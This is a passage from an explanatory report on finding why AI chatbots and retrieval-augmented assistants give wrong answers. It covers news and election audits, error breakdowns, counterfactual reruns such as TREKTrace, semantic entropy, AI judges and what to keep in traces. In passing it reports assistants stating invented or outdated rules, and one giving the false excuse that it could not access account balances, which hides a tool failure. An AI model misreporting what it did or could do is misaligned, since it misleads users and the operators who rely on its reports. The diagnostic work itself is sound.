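| *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* | 12% | A wrong choice among five options | 12% |

The EBU's 20% also includes misquotations. The 5% for Saturn is a minimum because it covers only two types of failure, invented rules and outdated guidance, and other types may also involve false statements. The last column still ranges from 0% to 36% because the audits differ in their questions, models and graders.

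Whether a model gives a false answer depends more on whether the falsehood in the question is familiar than on whether the question is hostile. De la Fuente and colleagues asked models leading questions that implied election fraud, and the models endorsed the false claim in only 1% of English answers and 2% of Spanish ones. Journalists had already debunked many of these claims, and the models drew heavily on their reports.

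Small mistakes in the questions sharply lowered chatbots' scores in the BBC news test. One question, for example, credited a figure to the Heritage Foundation when the article had credited it to another organisation. Four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on unaltered questions. On questions with one wrong detail, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%, close to chance. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so it sometimes noticed the mistake and still answered wrongly. A language model wrote the altered questions to be misleading, so the scores show how badly chatbots can do rather than their usual accuracy.

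### One false answer, several possible causes

Most auditors see only an answer and its links. In May 2025, a few weeks after Pope Francis died and Leo XIV succeeded him, three assistants in the EBU study answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis. A journalist would mark all three answers as outdated, but their links suggest that different faults caused them.

ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle that doesn't mention the claim. The page is unlikely to be the source, so the best guess is that the answer came from outdated training data. Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and gave the date of his death in the same reply, so it apparently had current information but failed to use it. Gemini gave no link, so there is little evidence of what caused its error.

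In other cases the source page was old. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The wording of a question can also contribute to the error. A month after Portugal's May 2025 legislative election, the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Copilot who had won the legislative elections, without naming a year, and Copilot correctly gave the result of the 2024 election. Most people would have meant the latest one. An auditor cannot tell whether Copilot misread the question, missed the newer result in its search, or never searched.

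Comparing many answers gives better clues to the cause of errors than inspecting one. A shortage of up-to-date pages, which de la Fuente and colleagues suspect in Arizona, should lower every model's accuracy. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83% across models, which suggests that the information was available and some models failed to find or use it. DeepSeek V4 Pro referred to the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers, and seems to have treated the end of its training data as the present.

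Asking about the same rule in two ways can also help explain why an answer leaves something out. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. The signature check was mentioned in 10 of 12 answers when the question was about this rule, but in only 4 of 36 when it was about voting by mail more generally. The models could evidently find the fact, so better data alone would probably not have fixed the omission.

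### The breakdowns by cause

The fullest breakdown is in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, which uses eight categories:

| Category | Share of errors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The system found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | It used a source on the same topic with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | It had the right information, but the scoring program could not read the reply |
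| Inference override | 8.2% | The model preferred its own reasoning or beliefs to the evidence |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | It attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | It misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | It confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | It dropped or misapplied a word such as "proposed" |

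The first two categories account for 71.5% of the errors, so the main problem was failing to get the right source to the model. In one Hindi example, the BBC article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%. The model found an English-language site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

The labels identify the cause less precisely than they appear to, even where the three language models that assigned them agreed. "Retrieval failure" covers cases where a search returned nothing useful, but it could also cover cases where the system never searched. Some of these failures may have a legal cause, because the BBC restricts automated access to its site. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Stanford HAI notes that a company that respects such restrictions is at a disadvantage in this test. All the queries came from US servers, which may have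 made English-language results more likely.

The eight categories do not include hallucination. In a multiple-choice test, a model that makes up a figure still has to pick one of the options, and its error may be counted as "retrieval failure". The 1.8% for dates is probably also too low, because the researchers found many confusions about time in the "source divergence" category.

In Saturn's breakdown, by contrast, more than half of the failures were omissions, 6.1% were invented rules and 2.3% were outdated guidance, according to Randall. About 3.5% of all answers therefore contained invented rules, and about 1.3% contained outdated guidance. Outdated information affected 6% of the English voting answers and 0.2% of the BBC news answers. The journalists in the EBU study called it one of the most common accuracy problems but did not publish a count. These figures depend too much on the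 subject and the labels to support a general estimate of how often each cause occurs.

### What an outside auditor would need to see

To identify the cause of an error, an auditor would need most of the trace, the stored record behind the answer. It would need to show whether the system searched, what it searched for, and which pages it received, as they were at the time. It should also include any tool payloads, stored information about the user, and the operator's instructions, including the date given to the model. Of the five leading products in the BBC news test, only Grok and Claude had published default instructions that the researchers could quote.

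Links are a poor substitute for a record of what the chatbot read. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three of them. One of the other six was about a mumps outbreak in 2012. In the EBU study, 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Researchers who query Gemini through Google's API get redirect links that their software cannot trace to the original page. A publisher can also correct a page after the chatbot has read it, so an auditor who follows the link later may find the right information there.

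Auditors can see more by using an API, but they are then testing a slightly different product, which may lack the consumer app's instructions and election safeguards. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models with a tool that recorded whether each one had searched. Meta offered no comparable API, so the researchers typed their questions into its chatbot and recorded only the answers and sources. Only the companies that run the apps most people use can supply the full trace.

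## Which tests can tell the causes apart?

A developer who has the full trace can do a counterfactual rerun, which means running the same case again with one part of the system changed and the rest held fixed, to see whether the error goes away. For example, if adding the right page corrects the answer, the missing page contributed to the error. If adding it makes no difference, the fault is somewhere else, or there is more than one fault.

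In an invented example, an online shop accepts returns within 30 days, but since January it has accepted sale items only within 14. An archived page still gives 30 days for everything. A customer who bought a jacket in the sale asks the shop's assistant, "How long do I have to return my jacket?" and it answers "30 days". The assistant can search the shop's pages and look up orders in a database that records whether each item was on sale. The wrong answer could come from the model's training, a search that missed the current page, the archived page, a misreading of the current page, a bad order record, or an assumption that the jacket was full price.

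### A quick check with two scores

Before rerunning anything, the developer can compare the answer with the text the system retrieved. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a rule based on two scores. Context recall measures how much of the information needed for the right answer is in the retrieved text. Faithfulness measures how much of the answer the retrieved text supports.

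| Context recall | Faithfulness | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | Retrieval |
| Adequate | Low | Generation |
| Adequate | Adequate | The reference answer or the judge |

In one example, an insurer's assistant tells an employee that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater, although an exclusion clause rules it out. If the clause never reached the model, the system may have split it between two chunks, ranked it too low, or withheld it because of an access rule. The people who maintain the documents and the search can fix these problems. If the model had the clause and contradicted it, the problem is with the model or its prompt.

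The researchers tested the rule on 600 simulated wrong answers, each with a planted cause. It attributed 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, left 34 undetermined, and matched the planted cause in 91% of cases. This shows that the rule works on simulated errors built around the distinction it draws, but real errors may not fit that distinction as neatly.

In a live system, an AI judge has to estimate both scores, and it can be wrong about whether the evidence is sufficient. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a system that keeps searching until a model decides it has enough evidence. That decision was correct 83.2% of the time on one set of multi-step questions, but only 54.4% of the time on trivia questions. In a version for Persian religious questions, it was correct 66.0% of the time (*FARSIQA*, Aghajani Asl and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025). Another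 model graded the decisions in both studies, so these figures are estimates too.

The rule can point to the wrong cause of the shop's error even when both scores are accurate. Suppose the search returned the current page, and the model answered "30 days" without finding out whether the jacket was on sale. Context recall is high because the page contains the 14-day limit for sale items, and faithfulness is high because the page gives 30 days for other items. Under the rule, these scores point to a fault in the reference answer or the judge, but the actual cause is frame collapse. The case does go to a person for review, but that person has to notice that the customer didn't say whether the jacket was on sale.

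An archived page causes the same problem. If the search returned both the archived page and the current one, and the model followed the archived one, then the retrieved text contained the needed fact and also supported the model's answer. The rule is good at distinguishing a missing page from an unsupported answer, but it cannot detect that the model relied on the wrong page.

### How TREKTrace works

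Hu and colleagues built TREKTrace, an automated procedure that adds reruns to this kind of check. It needs the question, the reference answer, the addresses of the gold pages, the original answer, and a record of the searches and their results. It begins by testing retrieval:

1. Compare the addresses of the gold pages with those of the retrieved pages. If all the gold pages are there, retrieval passes.
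2. If not, a model extracts the key fact from the gold pages and looks for it in the retrieved ones. Retrieval passes if they contain it, even if the fact is spread over several pages.
3. If the fact is missing, another model reads the search queries. If they asked for the right thing, the label is "retrieval". If they asked about the wrong person or date, for example, the label is "pre-retrieval".

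It then tests what the model does with the evidence:

1. Run the model again with the gold evidence alone. If the answer is still wrong, the label is "interpretation", and this test ends.
2. If the answer is right, run the model with the gold evidence and the original pages together, without marking which are which. If the answer is now wrong, the label is "distraction".

The reruns happen even when retrieval has failed, so one error can get a label from each test. An error that gets no label from any test is recorded as "randomness", which usually means it did not happen again.

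Suppose the shop's assistant answers correctly when given only the current page, but goes back to answering "30 days" when the archived page is included too. TREKTrace would label this as distraction. Removing the archived page from the index would help, but a search that found more pages would not.

If the assistant answers "30 days" from the current page alone, TREKTrace would label the error "interpretation". That label may be wrong, because the model may have read the page correctly but assumed the jacket was full price, or relied on an order record that wrongly listed it as full price. TREKTrace doesn't change the customer's question or a tool's payload, so it cannot distinguish these causes from a misreading.

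Developers of systems that remember past conversations use similar tests. *EvalMem* (2026) also reruns the model with ideal evidence and attributes the error to an earlier stage if the answer is then correct. *MemDerive* (2026) asks the system for each fact that the answer required. For 61% to 85% of the memory systems' wrong answers, the system could supply at least one needed fact on request but had not gathered it for the original question. The shop could try this by asking, "What is the return period for sale items?" If the assistant answers "14 days", the information is available, but the assistant did not gather it for the jacket question.

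### What TREKTrace found

Hu and colleagues applied TREKTrace to TREKBench-Wild, a set of 144 questions about fast-changing facts that they selected from three existing collections. These are the scores of some of the models, all set to reason at length:

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 51.4% |
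| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

The researchers also changed only the search tool. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search but between 36.1% and 43.1% with three others, all lower than its score with no search. Qwen3.8-27B did best with Claude's search, at 47.2%, and scored 42.4% with OpenAI's. So the fault may lie in how a model and a search tool work together, and replacing the search tool may help one model but harm another.

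TREKTrace then examined the errors of the two leading models. Among GPT-5.4's reviewed failures, 88.9% had at least one post-retrieval fault (interpretation or distraction), and 27.8% had a fault at or before retrieval. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Each pair adds up to more than 100% because some failures had both kinds of fault. Most post-retrieval faults were distraction, although interpretation errors became more common on harder questions.

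These percentages come from few cases. Together with the reported significance tests, they imply 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. It is fairly safe to conclude that post-retrieval faults were more common in this test, but the exact shares could easily change. The questions were also unusually difficult. One collection supplied 64 of the 144 questions, and its questions had been repeatedly revised until leading models consistently failed.

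TREKTrace needs a record of the retrieved pages. Gemini's own search tool does not provide one, so the researchers gave the model OpenAI's search instead. The Gemini result is therefore for a combination that Google does not sell.

#### Do people agree with its labels?

Two PhD students reviewed 94 errors and agreed with TREKTrace almost every time. The researchers report this as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

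κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

TREKTrace scored 0.930 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The few disagreements arose when it reported a retrieval failure even though another retrieved page contained the same information.

The reviewers used TREKTrace's own definitions and looked at the results of its reruns, so their agreement shows that the program applied its tests correctly, but not that the tests always identify the real cause. If the shop's customer had left out that the jacket was on sale, a reviewer following the same rules would also have called the error a misinterpretation.

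The reruns also differ slightly from the original runs. TREKTrace keeps up to 50,000 characters of each gold page but only the first 3,500 of any other page. This favours the gold pages, so the procedure may miss some cases of distraction.

### When the reference answer is out of date

An apparent error can also come from the test. Before assigning causes, Hu and colleagues checked whether the reference answers and the grading were right. Of the errors they found in the test data, 86% arose because something had changed since people wrote the answers. The correct answer had changed in 76% of the errors, and the gold page no longer supported the answer in another 10%.

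Suppose the shop wrote its test questions last year, when every item had a 30-day return period. An assistant that now correctly answers "14 days" for the jacket would fail the test, and a developer might waste time looking for a fault in its search. An assistant that still wrongly answers "30 days" would pass, and this error is harder to catch because nobody would examine it.

Testers can partly remedy this by storing a date with each reference answer and asking the question as of that date. Hu and colleagues did this for two of their three collections by telling the model which year to answer for. Saving a copy of the gold page as it was then also helps. For a shop, the simplest approach is probably to link each test question to the policy it depends on and recheck the answer whenever somebody edits the policy.

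### Why the shares differ between systems

Hu and colleagues found that most failures came after retrieval, but other studies found something else:

| System | Questions | Largest source of errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search | Fast-changing facts | Post-retrieval, 88.9% |
| Leung and colleagues' pipeline | Business, legal and medical documents | Generation, 32.7% |
| The same pipeline after repairs | The same | Generation, 53.9% |
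| FAIR-RAG | Four general-knowledge sets | Retrieval, 32.5% |
| FAIR-RAG | The trivia set alone | Retrieval, 47% |
| Conversation memory, keyword search | Past conversations | Retrieval, 87% |
| Conversation memory, combined search | The same | Retrieval, 61% |

The shares in the last two rows are calculated from results by Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*. They tested an agent on 1,540 questions about long conversations. With the same model and stored text, they replaced a keyword search with one that also compared meanings and used a second model to rank the results. Retrieval failures fell from 35.3% of all questions to 11.4%. Failures to use relevant text that the search had found barely changed, from 5.1% to 6.2%. Retrieval remained the main problem, but the better search reduced its share of the errors.

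The same arithmetic can make a part of the system look much less reliable when it has barely changed. After classifying 832 errors, Leung and colleagues changed how their pipeline split documents and passed more text to the model. The number of errors fell to 534. Generation's share rose from 32.7% to 53.9%, but the number of generation errors rose only from 272 to 288.

The errors a system makes also depend on its documents and questions. Leung and colleagues found no chunking errors in a second collection, because people had already cut its source documents into self-contained paragraphs. In tests by Aghajani Asl and colleagues, failures to find evidence were most common on trivia about obscure facts. On multi-step questions, the system more often misjudged whether its evidence was complete, and these misjudgments accounted for 28% to 32% of errors.

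Studies also use the same words for different things. Aghajani Asl and colleagues count an error as a retrieval failure even if no document in the collection contains the answer, and Yuan and colleagues do the same when the stored memories lack the necessary detail. A better search engine could not fix either problem. TREKTrace allows an error to have two labels, while Leung and colleagues assign each error to a single stage.

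#### How well a program can assign the stage

The classifier that Leung and colleagues built traces an error backwards from the answer. If enough of the needed text reached the model, it attributes the error to generation. Otherwise, it checks whether the reranker dropped text that the search had found, and if so, attributes the error to reranking. If not, it uses a model to check whether the main ideas in the question appear in the relevant chunks. It attributes the error to chunking if they don't and to retrieval if they do.

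This classifier matched the researchers' labels on 57.8% of 377 errors. Labeling every error a retrieval failure would have matched 42.7%. The published counts give a kappa of about 0.41, far below TREKTrace's 0.930, although the two tests used different labels and review methods. Of the 161 errors that the researchers attributed to retrieval, the classifier attributed 40 to generation. The researchers chose the earliest stage that had gone wrong, while the classifier checked the last stage first, so their labels could differ when several stages had failed.

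Among the 16 error types, the closest to frame collapse is a factual answer that does not address the question. The classifier chose this as the main type for only 14 of the 832 errors, and made-up content for 34 (4%). In one example, a user asked for the facts of a person's crimes and was told the person's sentence instead. That question was clear, though, and the test does not show how often a system misreads a vague one.

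A company therefore needs to set its repair priorities by classifying errors from its own documents and users, because it cannot rely on another system's breakdown of errors. It needs to repeat the classification after each major repair.

### Running the shop case five ways

The shop can test more causes than TREKTrace does by adding a few reruns. In each one, the answer counts as fixed if the assistant says 14 days, or gives both periods and explains which items they apply to. The five reruns are:

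- **No retrieval:** the assistant receives no pages.
- **Current page only:** it receives the current returns policy and no other page.
- **All pages:** it receives the current policy together with every page from the original search.
- **Item specified:** it receives the original pages, but the customer asks about "the jacket I bought in the sale".
- **Healthy payload:** it receives the original pages and question, but the developer replaces the order record with a correct one.

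If only one cause is at work, the developer should expect roughly these results:

| Cause | No retrieval | Current page only | All pages | Item specified | Healthy payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant did not search and used a rule from the model | Still 30 days | Fixed | Fixed | Still 30 days | Still 30 days |
| The search missed the current page | Varies | Fixed | Fixed | Still 30 days | Still 30 days |
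| The archived page misled the model | Varies | Fixed | Still 30 days | Varies | Still 30 days |
| The model misread the current page | Varies | Still 30 days | Still 30 days | Still 30 days | Still 30 days |
| The assistant did not look up the order and assumed full price | Varies | Still 30 days | Still 30 days | Fixed | No record to replace |
| The order record wrongly said full price | Varies | Still 30 days | Still 30 days | Varies | Fixed |

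The first two causes give nearly the same results, but the trace can separate them because it records whether a search took place. If the assistant still says "30 days" in the run without retrieval, the model's own knowledge may also have contributed to the original answer. The model may have followed the archived page partly because the page matched what it had learned. TREKTrace has no such run, so its "distraction" label can hide an influence from training.

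TREKTrace would label all of the last three causes "interpretation", but the final two reruns help to separate them. Specifying the item corrects the answer if the assistant had assumed full price. If the order record is wrong, the same change makes the customer's account conflict with the database, and the model could follow either, so replacing the record is the clearer test. Studies that inject faults into tools reverse this method by breaking a working tool.

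The change that corrects the answer in a test is not always the right fix. Adding "in the sale" to the question shows what was missing, but the shop can't rely on customers to mention it. The assistant should look up the order or state both periods.

### Several causes at once

When an error has two causes, changing one part at a time can miss both. Suppose the search missed the current policy and returned the archived one. Removing the archived page leaves the assistant with no policy, so it may give the wrong answer, "30 days", from its training. Adding the current page but keeping the archived one may not help either. If both changes fail on their own, a developer might wrongly conclude that neither page matters, even though making them together corrects the answer.

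Testing every combination of original and corrected parts would settle this, but five parts give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Starting with everything corrected and putting the original parts back one at a time takes fewer runs. If the archived page alone brings the error back, it is enough to cause the error. TREKTrace's reruns follow this logic, beginning with gold evidence and then adding the original pages.

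Sometimes either of two repairs would prevent an error. If the order lookup failed and the assistant then assumed full price, the shop could fix the database or have the assistant ask instead. The better choice is the repair that costs less or prevents more errors of other kinds, and looking for one true cause won't help the shop decide between them.

The result also depends on what the developer holds fixed. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) reports tests on systems that search in several steps, with a fault injected at a known step. When the evidence was still on topic and the fault was in the second step, repairing one step and freezing the others identified the faulty step in 59% of 51 cases. Regenerating the later steps after each repair identified it in only 14%, likely because regeneration can remove a fault in a later step, which makes an earlier step look responsible.

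An AI judge that diagnosed the same cases without a repair identified the right step in 49% of them. Only the rerun method was right in 11 cases, and only the judge was right in 6, a difference that could be due to chance. Reruns give stronger evidence in principle, but this test was too small to show that they locate the faulty step more often than the judge does.

### Answers that vary by chance

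A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single successful rerun proves little. If the unchanged system gives the wrong answer with probability r, the probability that n reruns are all correct after a change that did nothing is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If the assistant gives the wrong answer "30 days" in 30% of runs, a single rerun after a useless change will still be correct 70% of the time. It takes nine reruns for the probability that all of them are correct by chance to fall below 5%. A developer should therefore first run the unchanged case several times to find out how often the error occurs.

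TREKTrace's published rules use only one answer from each rerun. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time, whatever pages it has, and gets it wrong once after a search that found all the gold evidence. TREKTrace would label the error "interpretation" 30% of the time, "distraction" 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3) and "randomness" 49% of the time. About half the labels would suggest a specific fault, even though the pages made no difference. One rerun is therefore not enough to diagnose a single customer complaint. These mistakes matter less over many errors, because distraction that appears far more often than chance predicts is probably real.

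Repeated runs cost money. Hu and colleagues spent about $700 on all their experiments and say this is why they used no more than 144 questions. A shop investigating one answer needs only a few dozen short runs. It should save the original pages and payloads first, because a later search may return different ones.

### When there is no page to compare with

Most of these tests require gold evidence. Hu and colleagues took theirs from existing test collections, and the shop can use its own policy. For an ordinary question to a public chatbot, somebody would have to find the right page first. In a data void, that page may not exist, and then a developer can only test whether the assistant reports that it found nothing reliable.

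Supplying only the gold evidence also adds the right page and removes all the others at once, so the model has less to read. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this in HoH by replacing an outdated passage with a harmless one, which kept the number of passages the same. The shop could do the same by swapping the archived returns policy for a page about delivery times.

### Why training is the hardest cause to prove

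If the assistant says "30 days" when given no pages, the figure came from the model. The model may have learned this shop's old policy, learned that 30 days is a common return period and applied it here, or made the figure up. This test can't tell which, because a rerun can't remove a document from the model's training.

Changing the name of the shop can help narrow down the cause. If the model also outputs "30 days" for a shop that does not exist, it is probably not drawing on this shop's policy. If it gives that figure only for the real shop, it has more likely learned something specific about it. Getting the same figure after the developer rewords the question is another clue, though not proof. For political slant, comparing answers in several languages gives similar indirect evidence.

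Finding the old policy in the training data would not prove that it caused the wrong answer, because the model might have answered the same way without it. As with state media, proof would require retraining the model without that text. A shop using a commercial model can't do that, but if the model gets the return period right whenever it has the current page, the shop can fix the error by making sure that every question about returns retrieves that page.

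## What can monitoring of a live system catch, and what does it miss?

The shop could rerun the jacket question because it already knew that "30 days" was wrong. A live assistant may answer thousands of customers a day, and nobody has a list of correct answers to their questions, so monitoring relies on indirect signals, such as whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. Each signal can reveal some causes of error and miss others.

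*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects monitoring difficulties from three workshops and 87 papers. According to research it cites, correct answers to live questions often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never become available. Workshop participants also said that monitoring methods lack trusted standards. The report does not recommend particular methods, so it gives operators little guidance on what to measure.

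*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey of deployed agents with 20 case studies, describes a team whose agent handles insurance approvals. The team learns about errors only later, from consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients. Of the 31 survey respondents who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output and 52% used AI judges.

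### Asking the same question several times

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a signal for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that something as irrelevant as a random seed can change them. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar but wrong one.

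Their method asks the same question ten times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model decides. The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c. If the provider does not reveal the model's probabilities, the share of the ten answers with that meaning works about as well.

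Suppose the shop asks its assistant about the jacket ten times. If five answers give 30 days, three give 14 and two give 28, the entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers give 30 days, the entropy is 0, even though all ten are wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on models from 2023, without giving them any documents. The average AUROC was 0.790. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one, so chance is 0.5. Entropy calculated from the exact wording scored lower, at 0.691, because it also counts differences in phrasing that don't change the meaning.

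The researchers warned that their method does not help when a model has learned an error in training and repeats it consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared errors that varied with self-consistent ones, where 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

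The low scores largely follow from the definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have zero entropy. But other signals weakened too. A classifier trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 on science errors that varied and 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Compared with smaller models, larger models made fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeating the question may therefore reveal a smaller share of a stronger model's errors, although the largest model tested had only 72 billion parameters.

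*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested similar classifiers on numerical answers to financial questions. The classifiers helped most with answers the model gave confidently, where ordinary confidence measures provide little information. The paper recommends using them to decide which answers people should review first. However, a company can read activations only in models it runs itself, which rules out most commercial models.

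#### When a page makes the model more certain

Misleading passages can lower a model's uncertainty. Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LODESTAR*, gave Llama 3.1 8B one retrieved passage at a time and measured the entropy of the first token of its answer. Entropy averaged 1.22 nats for passages that two AI judges had labelled misleading and 1.33 for the rest.

Choosing the answer with the lowest entropy still scored higher on average than always using the search engine's top passage (0.515 versus 0.477, out of 1). But the chosen answer came from a misleading passage 30.3% of the time, slightly more often than a random choice would have (28.9%). An operator should therefore not treat a confident answer as evidence that the page behind it was reliable.

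### Ambiguity or missing knowledge?

Answers can also disagree because the question has several meanings. Canada had two prime ministers in 1920, Robert Borden until July and Arthur Meighen afterwards, so a model with the correct information may name either when asked who was prime minister that year. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that the content of the disagreement gives a clue to its cause.

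Their method collects ten answers and keeps the questions with high entropy. A second model then reads the answers and attributes the disagreement to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. To test the labels, the researchers clarified each question and measured how much the entropy fell. These are the results for questions from AmbigQA:

| Label | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 37.1% | 42.1% |
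| Both | 28.1% | 32.3% |
| Missing knowledge | 24.3% | 30.2% |

The order is what we would expect if the labels were right, but the gaps are modest. Some of the fall in every row may be due to chance, because the researchers selected questions with unusually high entropy and then measured them again. They also had no correct labels for comparison, so they could not tell how often the second model was right.

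When a question required knowledge the model lacked, the second model also named the missing fact, and a web search then supplied a passage about it. On difficult physics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.6% with no added passage to 72.2% with one. Because the baseline had no passage at all, searching for the original question might have helped as much.

This method misses frame collapse when the model always picks the same reading. If the shop's assistant treats every jacket as full price, it will answer "30 days" ten times. The entropy is then zero, so the second model never examines the question.

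### Checking the answer against the evidence

A groundedness check can catch many made-up details, but how many depends on what it counts as a failure. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a check that fails an answer only if it contradicts the supplied documents. Answers written without documents had nothing to contradict, so they scored higher (0.978) than answers written with them (0.893 to 0.902).

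*AuditKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for evaluating language models, uses a stricter rule that also fails claims the text does not support. A live system needs this rule because otherwise an answer based on old training data will pass whenever the system does not search. The rule also raises more false alarms because, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out, a claim can be true even though the supplied sources do not support it.

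Neither rule helps when the evidence itself is wrong, as with the archived returns page or the corrupted bank balance.

AuditKIT therefore adds seven checks that ordinary code can run on the trace and a dated copy of the document collection. One tests whether the documents were current on the date of the decision. Others test whether all the necessary evidence reached the model, whether the citations support the answer and whether the numbers are right. A check returns "unknown" instead of a score when it lacks the information it needs. Several checks work only if someone has listed the necessary evidence beforehand, so they suit planned test questions better than customer questions. The date check needs only good records of document versions.

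A publication date may not be enough for those records. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), adding dates to outdated documents changed models' answers very little, but large models responded almost perfectly once they were told explicitly when the information stopped applying. If the shop stores each policy's validity period, it can give that period to the model and flag any answer that relies on an expired page.

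### What an AI judge needs to see

An AI judge can look for any kind of error, but it needs the information that would reveal it. Sethi and colleagues gave their judge the tool's payload and a description of what the tool could do. Without the description, the judge could only have guessed whether the excuse "I am not able to access account balances" was true. With both, its labels agreed well with a person's (kappa = 0.89). The judge of financial answers likewise needed definitions of the data fields to recognise mislabelled figures.

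A judge without such information can reject almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. The early monitor by Kaynar and colleagues rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

Judges are also better at grading an answer than at explaining it. Kaynar and colleagues asked two judges to classify 216 runs into categories such as fabrication or repeating a failed call, and the judges agreed on 67% of them. They agreed on 94% when they instead compared the final answers with the correct ones. A live monitor usually faces the harder task, because it has no correct answer to compare against and the operator wants to know the cause.

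For general facts, a judge can search the web for the missing information. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of medical answers about pancreatic cancer, splits each answer into separate claims and gives them to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with web search. A claim counts as an error only if both models reject it. This should reduce false alarms, but it misses errors that only one judge flags, and both could rely on the same outdated page.

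Splitting the answer into claims probably helps too. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) added more and more factual errors to answers and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. AI judges tracked the errors less reliably than more explicit methods, such as classifying each sentence separately.

The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* that used AI judges all combined them with human review. In two of the case studies, the judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts review the responses with low ratings and a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, the experts would not see errors that the judge accepted with high confidence.

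### What to keep in the trace

A trace does not show by itself that an answer is false. It helps the operator find the cause once something else has raised suspicion, and a program can search it for known faults. These fields are the most useful:

| What to keep | Cause it can expose |
|---|---|
| Whether the system searched, and the query it sent | An answer from old learned knowledge, or a search for the wrong thing |
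| Each document's text, address, version, date and period of validity | An outdated or planted page |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and the status returned | A reported failure that the answer hides, or an input the server did not recognise |
| The raw payload | Missing or corrupted data marked as a success |
| Assumptions stated in the answer | One reading of an ambiguous question, chosen without telling the user |
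| The model version, the operator's instructions and the date given to the model | An old rule in the instructions, or errors that began with an update |

The payload should be the one the server sent, because the code between the server and the model can cut results short. A simple program can use the payload and the status to flag every empty or malformed payload that the server marked as a success. If the model writes a retrieval status line, the program can search for that line too.

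Assumptions are the hardest field to fill because the model's answer has to include them first. An operator can still check for answers that omit them. The shop's return period depends on whether an item was on sale, so the shop can flag any answer about returns that does not mention sales. This works only for details the operator has already identified as important.

The record can be hard to assemble when different companies run the model, the search and the tools. Participants in NIST's workshops described problems with logs scattered across such systems. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a single chain from the source data to the final action and its effect. Each stage would have a minimum set of fields, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. In practice, every component would need to store the same identifier for each request.

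### Privacy and cost

Traces contain what users typed and what the tools returned about those users. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data. Rao and colleagues note that companies may not be able to legally share logs without consent, and that times and details can help identify a user even when the log doesn't include a name.

An operator can limit the risk by storing a document's version number instead of its full text, provided that it keeps the old versions. It can also delete payloads after a fixed period unless an alarm or complaint concerns them. But deleting them too soon makes later investigation impossible. Air Canada admitted its chatbot's error only about three months after Moffatt's conversation, by which time any trace would have been gone under a 30-day limit.

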